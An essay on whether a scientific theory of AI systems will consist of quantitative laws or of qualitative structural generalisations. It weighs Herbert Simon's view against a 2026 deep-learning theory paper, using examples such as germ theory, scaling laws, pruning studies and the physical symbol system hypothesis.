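# What form a scientific theory of complex AI systems should take: formal laws or qualitative structural generalisations

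## Three kinds of theory and the systems in question

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to solve problems or to learn from examples. Researchers disagree about what a scientific theory of these machines would look like. Some expect equations like those of physics, while others expect general descriptions of how the systems are put together, closer to biologists' descriptions of cells.

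Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, leaned towards biology. In the abstract of an invited talk, Herbert Simon (1993) declared that there are no "Three Laws of Motion" of AI. Most of the field's theory, he held, consists of "laws of qualitative structure", as in molecular biology or geophysics. In April 2026 fourteen theorists of deep learning, the branch of AI that trains large neural networks, made the opposite forecast. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a mathematical theory of how networks learn is emerging. They call it learning mechanics, and they add that no mechanics is a qualitative science and that theirs will not be one either. (The Simon here is Jamie Simon of UC Berkeley, not Herbert.)

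The two positions contradict each other less than they seem to. Herbert Simon complained that AI's leading journal had drifted from describing programs to proving theorems about intelligence. The 2026 paper doesn't put much weight on theorems either. It favours accurate predictions of the average case over rigorous bounds on the worst case, and argues that its subject has turned from mathematics into an empirical science. Both sides therefore want experiments, but they disagree about whether the experiments will yield equations. This disagreement is easy to miss because "formal" can refer to both theorems and equations found by measurement.

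### What would count against each kind of statement

A theorem is a statement proved from stated assumptions. For example, if birthdays fall independently and evenly over 365 days, a room of 23 people has a slightly better than even chance of containing two who share a birthday. Only a mistake in the proof could refute this. If a researcher surveyed a hundred rooms of 23 people and found no shared birthday in any of them, the theorem would still hold, but the assumptions would be in doubt. The people in each room might, for instance, have been chosen to have different birthdays.

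A quantitative law is an equation relating measurable quantities. For example, Hooke's law relates the stretch of the spring in a kitchen scale to the load. The two are proportional, so if one kilogram stretches the spring two centimetres, two kilograms should stretch it four. This prediction can be checked with a ruler, and it fails when the load is heavy enough to overstretch the spring. Engineers therefore keep the law but specify the range of loads over which it holds.

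A law of qualitative structure is a short general statement of what a class of systems consists of or how it is organised. The term comes from *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture. One of their examples is the germ theory of disease, according to which most diseases come from tiny organisms that multiply in the body, and contagion is the passage of those organisms from one host to another. When three people in a house fall ill within a few days, a doctor who accepts the theory looks for something that they passed to one another. The theory contains no numbers and has many exceptions, such as scurvy, which comes from a lack of vitamin C. Newell and Simon did not think that exceptions make the theory less important, because its use is to guide people towards a kind of cause to look for, even though they may not find one.

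Physicians would have given up the germ theory of disease if they had looked for an organism in disease after disease and found none, or had found it as often in healthy people as in sick ones. One exception, such as scurvy, does not refute it. The cell doctrine, which holds that all living things are built of cells, seems easier to refute, since a single living thing without cells would disprove it. But a defender can always reply, as some do about viruses, that the thing is not alive. Such laws have a real weakness, because defenders can protect them through definitions. The better test is whether people who follow them keep making discoveries.

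A different weakness of theorems is that they can be true and still carry very little information about a real machine. The "no free lunch" theorem, proved by David Wolpert in 1996, shows that no single learning strategy can generalise, that is, do well on new examples, if the data are completely arbitrary. This is consistent with neural networks learning to handle images, speech and text by much the same method, because those data are far from arbitrary. Simon and colleagues sensibly conclude that these kinds of data must have some structure in common, but the theorem does not show what that structure is, which is what one would want to know.

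Classical learning theory met a related difficulty. Its guarantees suit simple models with few adjustable numbers, but neural networks have very many and generalise much better than the guarantees require. The proofs are correct, but they don't explain why the networks do so well.

### Programs that people write and networks that they train

Newell and Simon were confident that one could study programs by opening them up. Programs are designed objects, they pointed out, not black boxes. Nobody needs a hundred copies of a theorem-proving program to establish that it gets lost among too many possibilities: a few runs and a look at the code will show the flaw. This works because somebody wrote every line for a reason, and a reader can usually recover the reason. (They did still need the few runs. Knowing every line of a program is not the same as knowing what it will do.)

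A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its input is a list of numbers. Each of the network's many small units multiplies the numbers it receives by its own parameters, adds the results, applies a simple rule (for instance, replacing a negative total with zero) and passes the outcome on. These intermediate outcomes are called activations. They change with the input, while the parameters stay fixed after training.

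Training is the process that sets the parameters. The training program starts them at random values, runs the network on examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Then it nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The basic version of the rule fits on one line:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

θ(t) stands for all the parameters at step t, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each parameter, and η for the step size, or learning rate. For example, a network might have a single parameter and a loss of (θ − 3)². If training starts at θ = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the slope is −6, so the rule moves θ to 0.6 and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76. The next step moves θ to 1.08, and later steps bring it closer to 3. A large network updates billions of parameters at once, and the slope for each one depends on the current values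 of the others.

A language model is a network trained on text to predict the next token, which may be a word or part of one. Its loss is high when it gives a low probability to the token that comes next. Researchers often restate this loss as perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, about as uncertain as someone guessing among eight equally likely tokens.

The code that does all this can be short. In *microgpt*, Karpathy presents a complete 200-line program that trains and runs a small language model, and he describes everything beyond it as a matter of efficiency. His more practical nanochat, a full chatbot with a web interface, has about 8,000 lines, and Willison (2025) reports in *nanochat* that about $100 of rented computing is enough to train a version that can hold a conversation. A patient programmer could read either program from beginning to end. But nobody wrote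 the models' parameters, and no comments explain what each one is for. Even microgpt, trained on about 32,000 first names so that it can invent new ones, has 4,192 parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions.

Simon and colleagues observe that a network's architecture, data, loss and learning rule are all explicit, and that an experimenter can record every parameter and activation at every step. Few sciences have anything like this access. The obstacle to a theory, on their account, is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*": an enormous number of parts interact, and inspecting the known rule for adjusting them does not show what arrangement they will settle into. Complexity in this sense is more than size, because even a very long tax program has an arrangement that people chose.

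### What a theory is for

People want a theory to do at least four things: predict what a system will do, explain why, guide the design of better systems, and guarantee that certain things will never happen. A good theory often does only some of these.

Scaling laws help with prediction and design but do not explain. They are equations that give a network's loss from its size, the amount of training data and the computation used. They predict well enough that developers use them to decide how to spend a computing budget. Yet Simon and colleagues concede that "we still do not know" why the loss follows such a curve or what sets its steepness. Germ theory, by contrast, explains an epidemic and gives surgeons a reason to boil their instruments, but on its own it will not forecast the number of cases next month.

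Only theorems provide guarantees. If an engineer must show that a controller can never exceed some limit, a regularity that has held in every test so far is not enough, since the next case may be an exception. A proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, but whether the machine satisfies them is an empirical question.

Design can progress a long way without theory. Simon and colleagues recall that working steam engines came before thermodynamics and helped inspire it, and that the theory went on to explain much more than engines. Deep learning has so far followed the same order, with most of its methods coming from trial and error.

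The disagreement over form may therefore be partly a disagreement over purpose. The 2026 paper aims, among other things, to spare engineers the tuning of training settings, and a theory has to give numbers to do that. Herbert Simon wanted to know which components and processes intelligent programs share, and an equation may not be the natural way to answer that question.

### Gases, organisms and trained networks

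The form of a theory depends on the system as well as the theory's purpose, because some systems seem to suit equations better than others. In *Science and Complexity*, the mathematician Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation proposed an influential way of sorting them (Weaver, 1948). He began with problems of simplicity, which involve two variables or at most a handful, such as the path of one ivory ball on a billiard table. With ten or fifteen balls, the calculation becomes unmanageable in practice. With millions of balls on a huge table, it becomes easier again if one stops asking about any particular ball, because statistics can answer questions such as how many balls per second hit a given stretch of the rail.

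Weaver called this disorganised complexity. *Disconnected, fragmented, or united?* (2015), a review of network science, gives the study of gases by Boltzmann, Maxwell and Gibbs as the classic case. Life insurance is another example. An insurer does not know when a given customer will die, but it stays solvent because it knows how long customers live on average.

The statistical method depends on disorder. Weaver asked his readers to imagine the same balls lined up parallel to one rail and rolling straight away from it. They would never collide or touch two of the four rails, and the statistical answers would be wrong, although the number of balls had not changed. Weaver used the term "organised complexity" for problems in which the arrangement of the parts affects the outcome. His examples included the opening of an evening primrose, the price of wheat, and a poison whose mirror-image molecule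 is harmless despite containing the same atoms. For these, he wrote, "something more is needed than the mathematics of averages." A theory of an organism has to distinguish between its parts, whereas a theory of a gas can ignore which molecule is which.

A trained neural network is harder to place among these kinds than an untrained one, which is highly disorganised because the program has drawn its parameters at random. There are reasons to think that some of this disorganisation survives training. Simon and colleagues describe calculations in which the number of units in each layer goes to infinity and the theorist can ignore what each unit is doing, much as the gas law PV = nRT relates pressure, volume and temperature without describing individual molecules. Experiments on pruning, which means setting parameters to zero, seem to support the same view. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure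 of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier work in which 30 to 50 per cent of a language model's parameters could be removed without any retraining. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the simple method in that work removes the parameters closest to zero rather than a random sample, so it does not show that the parts are interchangeable.

In some models, a single parameter matters far more than any one molecule does in a gas. Subramanian and colleagues set one of Mistral-7B's roughly seven billion parameters to zero, and its score on a test of four-choice questions fell from 80.3 to 25.6 per cent, about what guessing would give. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest parameters of a certain type and saw no effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal. That may be right, but they also chose the parameters differently.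 For Mistral they used a position that earlier researchers had found by tracing unusually large activations, while for the other models they chose by parameter size alone. Those models may have critical parameters that a search by size does not find.

An average can also conceal damage to the organisation. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2, a small and much-studied language model. Earlier researchers had identified 26 of its components, called attention heads, that together complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Faumi removed 30 per cent of another kind of component, the neurons, choosing them by the size of their parameters. All 26 heads were still in place, but some of them now pushed the output towards the wrong name, and the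 model chose correctly only 17.7 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Yet its perplexity was 74.6, against 140.1 for a version that had lost attention heads at random, so by the usual average it appeared less damaged. This is one old model and one task, so the result should not be given too much weight.

There may be no single answer. Weaver was classifying problems, not objects, and his examples show that one object can pose both kinds of problem. An insurer can treat a customer's death as a matter of averages, while the biochemistry of ageing, which has a good deal to do with that death, is a problem of organised complexity. A trained network could well be similar. Someone planning a training run needs to know the average loss, and the comparison with a gas may be good enough for that. Whether the model will give the drink to the right person depends on its organisation, and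 the perplexity of Faumi's damaged GPT-2 would have misled anyone who needed to know this.

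## Simon's case for laws of qualitative structure

The three-paragraph abstract of Herbert Simon's 1993 talk uses the phrase "laws of qualitative structure" without defining it. Most of the argument behind it is in older texts. Simon and Newell explained the phrase in their 1975 lecture, where they also gave a reason why some sciences keep such laws while others outgrow them. Simon explained why he thought computer scientists must experiment in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996), first published in 1969. Two years after the talk, he argued that AI is an empirical science in *Artificial Intelligence: An Empirical Science* (1995), which appeared in the journal whose drift towards theorems he had criticised.

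### What the laws do for a science

Newell and Simon begin by claiming that every science must characterise the systems it studies, and that this characterisation is always qualitative because it sets the terms in which researchers can then ask for detail. A biologist who wants to measure how fast cells divide must already believe in cells. Newell and Simon use the history of the cell doctrine to argue that such short, general statements matter to a science, though they admit the statements might seem to add little. Biologists lost a good deal of effort before they accepted the doctrine, and accepting it transformed their work.

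This may well be true, but if every science has laws of qualitative structure, their presence in AI doesn't show that AI will have little else, which Simon later needed to show. Physics also rests on statements about what things consist of, and it has equations as well.

The cell doctrine shows how little such a law can contain. At first it was one sentence and some vague ideas about how large a cell can be. Biologists worked out the inside of the cell later. Newell and Simon add that all cells have a nucleus, which is false, because bacteria have none. Nobody has given up the cell doctrine over this, because the nucleus, as Newell and Simon themselves treat it, is one of the later details and not part of the doctrine. A qualitative law can therefore survive mistakes about the things it describes.

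Plate tectonics holds that the earth's surface consists of a few dozen plates, which move against, over and under one another. Newell and Simon observe that geologists accepted the theory only when it explained many details that fitted together, such as the matching plants, animals and rock layers of West Africa and north-eastern South America. This is a different kind of evidence from a precise measurement, and no single match would have been enough. They add that once the theory was accepted, evidence for it seemed to be everywhere, because geologists now saw the world in its terms. They meant this as praise, but it is also a reason for caution, since someone who sees everything in terms of a theory will find support for it everywhere. The two coasts are better evidence because they could easily have failed to match.

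Newell and Simon thought AI was going through the same two stages as the germ theory. In much of the early work on that theory, researchers identified organisms, described them and traced their life histories, and they asked what a germ is only afterwards. AI researchers had first written programs for almost any task that seemed to call for intelligence, and by 1975 they were looking for the mechanisms those programs had in common.

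### Why atomism turned into arithmetic

Simon includes the fourth example, atomism, for contrast. John Dalton's early nineteenth-century version was a typical law of qualitative structure. It held that elements consist of small, uniform particles, which differ from one element to another. But it soon led to quantitative results. Twelve grams of carbon combine with 16 grams of oxygen to make carbon monoxide, and with 32 grams to make carbon dioxide. If every atom of an element has the same weight and chemical reactions never split atoms, then carbon dioxide must have twice as many oxygen atoms per carbon atom as carbon monoxide does. Chemists built a table of atomic weights from many such ratios. Anyone who calculates with the table already assumes the original doctrine, so stating it separately adds nothing.

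Newell and Simon attribute the difference to variety. The kinds of atom are so simple and so few that quantitative theories could absorb the whole qualitative hypothesis. Cells, plates and germs vary so much that the qualitative principle stays distinct and its contribution is still visible. They state this criterion in two sentences, without further argument, although it is the closest thing in these texts to a reason why AI should resemble biology more than mechanics.

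As they state it, the criterion has a problem. By their own count there are only a few dozen plates, while about ninety elements occur naturally. If a small number of kinds were enough, geologists should have had an easier task than chemists. Uniformity within a kind is probably the better test. One sample of oxygen is much like another (isotopes aside), so a chemist can measure it once and use the result everywhere. A geologist who studies the Pacific plate learns much less about the African one. With this test, the criterion is close to Weaver's distinction between disorganised and organised complexity. It is just as hard to apply to neural networks, whose units are about as uniform as atoms when built but not after training.

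### Building a program to find out

Newell and Simon describe each new machine or program as an experiment. They called their discipline "empirical" rather than "experimental" only because some of its methods, like those of astronomy and geology, do not fit the usual picture of a laboratory. Simon seems to have dropped this reservation later, since the bibliography ML Anthology lists his 1993 talk as *Artificial Intelligence as an Experimental Science*.

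Simon argued that a program can be an informative experiment even though its author knows what is in it, and his example was the history of time-sharing. A time-sharing system lets many people use one computer at once by switching rapidly among their jobs. Its designers knew every component, but they had only fragments of theory about how a whole system would behave when users made different demands on it. Most of the early designs had serious deficiencies, and most predictions of performance were badly wrong. The designers made progress by building systems, watching them and modifying them. Simon allowed that a theory might have made these experiments unnecessary, but none did, and he knew of nobody close to the work who could say how one might have.

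Simon thought the same of programs that play games or look for proofs. Such a program may be only moderately large, but it has to search an enormous set of positions or formulas, and too little is known about that set to predict how well the program will do. Experiments with these programs yielded numbers as well as general impressions, and Simon wrote that they were beginning to give "precise knowledge" of how much a given rule of thumb reduces the search.

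Simon's example of a general statement that comes from building computers is that almost all of them consist of an active processor, a memory, and input and output devices, and that they do essentially one thing at a time. He proposed a natural history of computers, in which researchers would study them as they might study rabbits or chipmunks.

The comparison with rabbits has a weakness, because engineers can redesign computers. The division into processor and memory has lasted, but the remark about doing one thing at a time does not hold for the chips on which developers now train neural networks, which carry out thousands of operations at once. A generalisation about artefacts describes what people have chosen to build so far, and it can stop being true when engineers choose to build something different.

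Chess is a more serious case. Newell and Simon considered it an important empirical finding of their field that brute-force search, which relies on speed rather than on selecting moves worth examining, had become a much less promising route to good chess. Their evidence was that chess programs were examining a million branches or more with modest results, while grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion. The programs of 1975 had been a poor guide because they ran on slow machines, and speed mattered more than their results suggested. Newell and Simon had also written that nothing in theory ruled such a program out. Still, it seems that a researcher who had plotted playing strength against search depth would have been less likely to draw the wrong conclusion than one who compared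 kinds of program.

### What Simon wanted mathematics for

Simon was not hostile to mathematics. He was a mathematical economist, among other things, and he thought that computers are suited to mathematical treatment because so little about their behaviour depends on what they are made of. But he rejected the inference that computer science must therefore be a branch of mathematics.

The work he singled out for praise is John von Neumann's theory of reliability, which deals with how to build a reliable system from unreliable parts. The components are simple switches, each with a stated probability of working correctly, and the problem is to connect them so that the whole works much more often than any one of them. The simplest version of the idea is to make three copies of a component and take a majority vote. If each copy fails independently with probability p, the vote goes wrong only when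 at least two fail:

P(failure) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 0.01 this comes to about 0.0003, so a system of three parts that each fail 1% of the time fails about 0.03% of the time. The part that counts the votes can also fail, and von Neumann had to allow for that. Simon's point was that the parts could be neurons, relays or transistors. Physiologists understood neurons very imperfectly, while engineers understood relays thoroughly, but the same theory applies to both because it depends only on the failure rate and the pattern of connections. It is therefore possible to have a mathematical theory of a system without a detailed theory of its components. This should encourage deep learning theorists, who also cannot say what each parameter is for.

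In their 1975 lecture, Newell and Simon left less room for theorems about problem solving. They called the mathematical support for the main search techniques "miniscule", although they mentioned some results, including theorems about alpha-beta pruning, a procedure that lets a game program skip moves that cannot affect its choice. If a program looks ahead four moves, two for each side, with 30 options at every turn, there are 30⁴ = 810,000 final positions. If it happens to examine the best moves first, alpha-beta needs to evaluate only 1,799 of them. This theorem has much more content than "miniscule" suggests, but it covers only the best case. How close a real program comes to 1,799 depends on how well it guesses which moves are good, and that can be found only by experiment.

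In both examples the mathematics works because the problem has a simple structure that somebody can write down. Simon described the same limit in economics in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992). Economists often predict what people will do by calculating what would be best for them. He argued that this succeeds only in very simple worlds, such as a choice between a ten-dollar bill and a one-dollar bill, or in worlds with enough mathematical structure to make the calculation possible. Elsewhere the prediction depends on what people know and which options occur to them, which economists have to find out by observation. He had watched one discipline replace observation with deduction, which probably contributed to his alarm when he thought he saw AI doing the same.

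### Programs as equations

In the same 1992 article, Simon blurred the contrast between formal and qualitative theory by claiming that a computer program is "literally, not metaphorically" a system of difference equations. A difference equation gives the state of a system at one step from its state at the step before, as the training rule in the previous section does. Similarly, a program and its current input determine the next state of the computer's memory. Simon concluded that using a program that contains Newton's laws to explain the path of Mars is no different in principle from using a program that contains rules of grammar to explain how a person understands a sentence.

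If Simon was right, a program is a formal theory, and he spent much of his career writing such theories. His case for qualitative laws therefore can't have been an objection to exactness. The laws of qualitative structure belong to a second level, where a researcher compares many programs and asks what they share. Simon had something like this in mind as early as 1957, when he forecast that theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*.

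Simon's programs are more precise than his qualitative laws but cover fewer cases. He wrote programs that reproduce, step by step, how people solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. He needed several because people use different strategies, and each program gives an exact account of one strategy for one puzzle. The qualitative law that people solve problems by searching selectively covers all these strategies but does not predict anyone's next move.

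Counting every program as a theory is a problem, especially for trained networks. A network's code and parameters are a system of difference equations by Simon's definition, and they are a completely accurate theory of the network because they determine everything it will do with a given input. But they barely help someone who wants to understand it. The programs Simon had in mind have a similar problem, because many of their lines are there only to make them run on a particular machine, and a reader has to be told which lines are the theory. In both cases a researcher still has to find a shorter description, and calling programs formal theories doesn't settle whether that description will be an equation or a sentence.

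Simon did not think that it must always be a sentence. He dismissed "forgetting follows a power law" as too simplistic and general to explain much. (A power law makes one quantity proportional to another raised to a fixed exponent. Scaling laws usually have this form too, so he would presumably have had the same complaint about them.) But he approved of an equation when its numbers describe the parts of the system and somebody has measured them beforehand. His example concerns short-term memory, which holds material for about two seconds unless the person rehearses it. Other experiments had shown that it takes about 300 milliseconds to retrieve a familiar word or phrase and about 80 milliseconds to pronounce each syllable. The longest list a person can repeat should therefore satisfy

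2,000 = 300C + 80S

where C is the number of familiar items and S the number of syllables. For words of one syllable this gives about five words, and for words of four syllables about three. This is a quantitative law, and it explains as well as predicts, because each number stands for a step in the process.

Laws like this are hard to find for a system that learns. A law states something that stays the same, but people change their behaviour with the task and with what they already know. Simon, who had titled a 1990 review article *Invariants of Human Behavior*, advised psychologists to look for the constants in the limits on adaptation, such as the two-second memory. He insisted that nobody could deduce these limits from first principles, and that psychologists had to find them by studying behaviour.

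### The argument in five premises

Simon did not lay out the 1993 argument as premises, but with the help of the earlier texts one can reconstruct it in this way:

1. People have learned most of what they know about machine intelligence by building programs and examining how they perform. This is an empirical claim about the history of the field, and for the 35 years that Simon had in view it seems right.
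2. Nobody can work out in advance, from the design alone, how a complex program will behave. This is empirical too, because it concerns what people and their tools can manage. Time-sharing supports it, but a good theory could make it false for some class of systems.
3. What researchers find when they compare programs is mostly shared components and processes, and seldom a numerical relation. This is an empirical claim for which Simon offered no count. It also depends on what researchers measure: if nobody makes the same program ten times larger and records the result, nobody will find a law about size.
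4. Intelligent programs vary too much for a quantitative theory to absorb such findings in the way that chemistry absorbed atomism. This is an empirical forecast. The criterion behind it comes from the 1975 lecture, and Simon did not repeat it in the abstract.
5. Researchers who insist on proofs too early neglect methods that work. This is an empirical claim about how research communities behave.

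He concluded from these that AI theory has consisted, and will continue to consist, mostly of laws of qualitative structure, and that too much attention to logic and mathematics would stifle progress.

The claim that programs vary too much is the weakest of the five, and the forecast depends on it. In the abstract Simon relied instead on a remark about complexity: computers are real objects, and simple formalisms cannot fully capture the complexity of their behaviour. Read literally, this is compatible with a good deal of mathematics, since a formalism can be useful without capturing everything. It is also a poor reason for thinking that AI has no laws of motion, because simple laws often produce complicated behaviour. Simon knew this well. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* he described the weather as a case in which scientists already have the basic equations and need a computer to find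 out what follows from them. (In the same book he wrote that simple general laws govern much of what computers do, because a good part of their apparent complexity comes from their surroundings.)

The abstract also conflates two claims that need different evidence. One is that theorems about intelligence have been unhelpful, and the other is that AI will never have quantitative laws like Newton's laws of motion. Nobody derived Newton's laws from logic, so the first claim doesn't support the second. Almost all of Simon's evidence concerns theorems, so it bears only on the first claim.

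Simon's evidence on theorem proving is better, although not as good as he thought. Newell and Simon describe how researchers in automated theorem proving, influenced by mathematics and logic, resisted any rule of thumb that they could not prove complete, meaning that it would find a proof whenever one exists. Few selective methods pass that test, so the programs kept searching almost everywhere and were overwhelmed by the number of possibilities, until researchers began to consider more selective rules. Newell and Simon found the demand for completeness ironic, since logicians had shown that for most interesting mathematical systems no procedure can settle every question.

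Their example of a rule that helped, the set-of-support strategy, is a problem for their argument. The strategy makes a program work backwards from the statement it is trying to prove instead of combining axioms at random. The people who introduced it in the 1960s also proved it complete, under a mild condition. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon's list of advances guided by experiment begins with the Herbrand theorem, a result in pure logic, and the resolution principle, which came with its own completeness proof. Proofs and experiments seem to have helped each other in this field. Simon warned only against a "premature or excessive preoccupation" with formalisation, and these examples are consistent with that weaker claim.

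### The logicists' case

In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers divided themselves into neats, who wanted clean formal foundations, and scruffies, who built whatever worked. The logicists, whose work Simon was criticising, were the clearest examples of neats. They wanted machines to represent knowledge as sentences in a formal language and to reason by rules of inference. Simon doesn't fit either label well. He built programs first and generalised afterwards, as the scruffies did, but unlike many of them he tested his programs against detailed records of people thinking aloud.

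Nils Nilsson, a leading logicist, disagreed with Simon about what AI studies. In *Artificial Intelligence: Engineering, Science or Slogan?* (1982), he held that AI is mainly about languages for representing knowledge and techniques for manipulating that knowledge. On this view, AI is something like applied mathematics, with methods that people can use in many other fields. Its researchers should usually care more about the general form of a language than about the particular facts written in it, though Nilsson made an exception for everyday common-sense knowledge.

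If that is the subject, it makes sense to want theorems. Suppose someone proposes a rule for drawing conclusions and asks whether it can ever lead from true statements to a false one. A proof will settle the matter, whereas running the rule on a thousand examples won't. Simon's objection has little force here because the question is about the rule, not about how a large program will perform with it. The objection applies again when someone asks whether a machine that reasons this way can plan a journey well in the time available.

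John McCarthy, who invented the programming language Lisp and was the most prominent of the logicists, worried instead about unstated assumptions. In a chapter hosted on the SWI-Prolog website, he argued that AI researchers who do not state their philosophical assumptions usually have some anyway, and that these are often wrong enough to get in the way of building intelligent systems. His own first assumption was that the world exists independently of the people who know about it. This is a good argument for writing assumptions down. A program may work because of something its author assumed and never tested, and then nobody will know why it fails elsewhere. The brute-force chess programs of 1975 are a fair example, since the verdict on them took the speed of the day's computers for granted. But assumptions can be written in plain English, so the argument supports explicitness more than it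 supports logic.

Since 1993, Simon's warning against waiting for proofs has held up better than his forecast of laws of qualitative structure. The inventors of deep learning's methods did not wait for proofs, but the scaling laws later found by experiment are equations.

### Whether the findings are empirical at all

A more radical objection came from philosophy. Davor Pećnjak observes that the philosophers who have considered the question, including Daniel Dennett and André Kukla, mostly take AI to be an a priori science, one whose truths people can establish by reasoning alone, while AI researchers mostly think it empirical. Kukla raised the question in *Is AI an empirical science?* (1989). Five years later, in *Medium AI and experimental science*, he argued against the idea that AI researchers are discovering empirical laws about a new type of thing in the world, the artificial computing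 system. He concluded that AI is either an a priori science like mathematics or a branch of engineering, depending on how one classifies such systems.

The argument could be that a program with a fixed input has a fixed output, which a patient person could work out with a pencil, so running the program only saves labour. On this view, someone who runs a theorem prover and finds that it gets lost has only done a longer calculation, and has no more made an empirical discovery than someone who uses a calculator to find that 17 × 23 is 391. If the claim is instead about the physical machine, it is only that a device does or doesn't do what its makers wanted. Engineers establish things like that every day without calling them laws of nature.

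*Are AI and mechanics empirical disciplines?* (1999) replies briefly that the argument confuses statements about physical computing devices, which people test by experiment, with statements about abstract models of those devices, which they can prove. The comparison with mechanics seems to me the most useful part of the reply, though it may show too much. Anyone can prove that a planet obeying Newton's equations around a single sun moves in an ellipse, but astronomers have to find out whether Mars does. If such proofs made AI an a priori science, they would make mechanics one too.

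Pećnjak (2003), in *Artificial Intelligence: A Priori or Empirical Science?*, takes the middle position that AI has both mathematical and empirical parts, and that a single empirical part is enough to make a science empirical in a minimal sense. This criterion leaves open how much of AI's theory depends on experiment, which is what Simon and the logicists disagreed about.

Simon had in effect answered the objection before Kukla made it. He granted that all correct reasoning is a system of tautologies, so the consequences of a set of assumptions are already contained in them, but added that "only God can make direct use of that fact." Everyone else has to work out the consequences slowly, making mistakes, and running a program is one way to do it. Simon thus accepted the philosophical point but denied that it matters much to working scientists. He even thought mathematics was less deductive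 than it looks, citing Bertrand Russell's remark that the main reason for accepting a set of basic principles is that ordinary mathematics follows from them, which is an inductive reason.

His time-sharing example supports a stronger answer, because the performance of those systems depended on what their users would ask for, which was not in the code. A trained network depends on the world in the same way. Its training text records what people happened to write, and no one can deduce from the program what regularities that text contains. This answers an objection Kukla could make, that nothing empirical remains because the finished parameters follow by arithmetic from the program, the text and the random starting values.

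## The physical symbol system hypothesis as a test case

In their 1975 lecture, Newell and Simon proposed a law of qualitative structure for AI: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." They insisted that this was an empirical generalisation, not a theorem, and that only evidence about the natural world could count for or against it. Researchers have had about fifty years to collect that evidence, so the hypothesis's record gives some idea of how to test such a law.

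### What the hypothesis claims

A physical symbol system is a machine that builds, stores and changes structures of symbols. A symbol is a physical pattern, such as a pattern of voltages, and symbols that are physically related form an expression. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in a way that depends on it. For example, the address of a location in a computer's memory designates whatever is stored there, because the machine can use the address to fetch or change it. A system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process. A computer does this whenever it runs a program stored in its memory.

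Newell and Simon also required that a symbol can designate any expression, that the system can create and alter any expression, that expressions last until something changes them, and that there is practically no limit on how many the system can hold. An ordinary computer comes close enough to meeting these conditions. A thermostat doesn't meet them because it can't build a new expression out of old ones, though its metal strip arguably designates the room temperature.

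The hypothesis contains two claims:

- Necessity: every system that has general intelligence is a physical symbol system.
- Sufficiency: for every physical symbol system above a certain size, there is some way of organising it that gives it general intelligence.

Newell and Simon used "general intelligence" to mean roughly the range of intelligence that people have. A system with general intelligence can behave in ways that suit its own ends in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

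### What would refute each claim

A single counterexample would refute the necessity claim: something with general intelligence that is not a physical symbol system. The difficulty is in establishing the "not". Newell and Simon wrote that any intelligent system "will prove upon analysis" to be a symbol system, but they gave no procedure for the analysis and no point at which a researcher should give up. Nobody in 1975 could open a brain and look for symbols. They relied instead on programs that reproduced the steps people reported while solving problems, and on the absence of serious rivals. The rival theories in psychology, they complained, were so vague that one could easily reinterpret them as theories of information processing. That may have been fair to the rivals, but a hypothesis that absorbs its competitors so easily should also worry its supporters. (They did not list neural networks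 among the rivals, although Frank Rosenblatt had built networks that learn in the late 1950s.)

The sufficiency claim is much harder to refute. If a program fails to show general intelligence, a defender can reply that it was too small, since the claim covers only systems "of sufficient size" and nobody has said what size that is. If a larger program also fails, the defender can reply that it was badly organised, since the claim is only that such a system "can be organized further" to show general intelligence. Failed programs therefore cannot refute the claim. A proof that human intelligence depends on something no computer can do would refute it, but nobody could get such a proof by writing programs.

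A single successful program would almost establish sufficiency, because physical symbol systems are universal machines, and any of them with enough memory can imitate any other. Building programs could therefore confirm the sufficiency claim but not refute it.

The research method, which Newell and Simon compared to the early search for germs, had the same bias. By 1975 AI researchers had written scores of programs, perhaps hundreds, each for a task that seemed to require intelligence. This approach was productive, but it meant that every task nobody could yet program counted as work still to be done rather than as evidence against the hypothesis.

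### The heuristic search hypothesis

Even if intelligent systems are symbol systems, that does not explain how they solve problems. Newell and Simon therefore offered a second law, the heuristic search hypothesis. It holds that a symbol system represents possible solutions as symbol structures, and solves a problem by generating and modifying these structures until one passes the test for a solution. The search has to be heuristic, or guided by rules of thumb, because the possibilities soon become too many to examine, as in chess.

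The hypothesis came with some fairly definite expectations. Progress should come much more from choosing better what to examine than from examining more. Experts should search little because they recognise so many patterns. Newell and Simon estimated that a chess program might have to store something like 50,000 patterns to play at master level.

Deep Blue's 1997 win went against the first of these expectations because it relied on speed. But Deep Blue still won by searching, so the win did not count against the hypothesis itself. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero program gave the expectation some support. It used a neural network to pick out promising moves, and it beat one of the strongest conventional programs while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with its opponent's 70 million. Selectivity did matter, but it came from training rather than from rules that a programmer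 had worked out.

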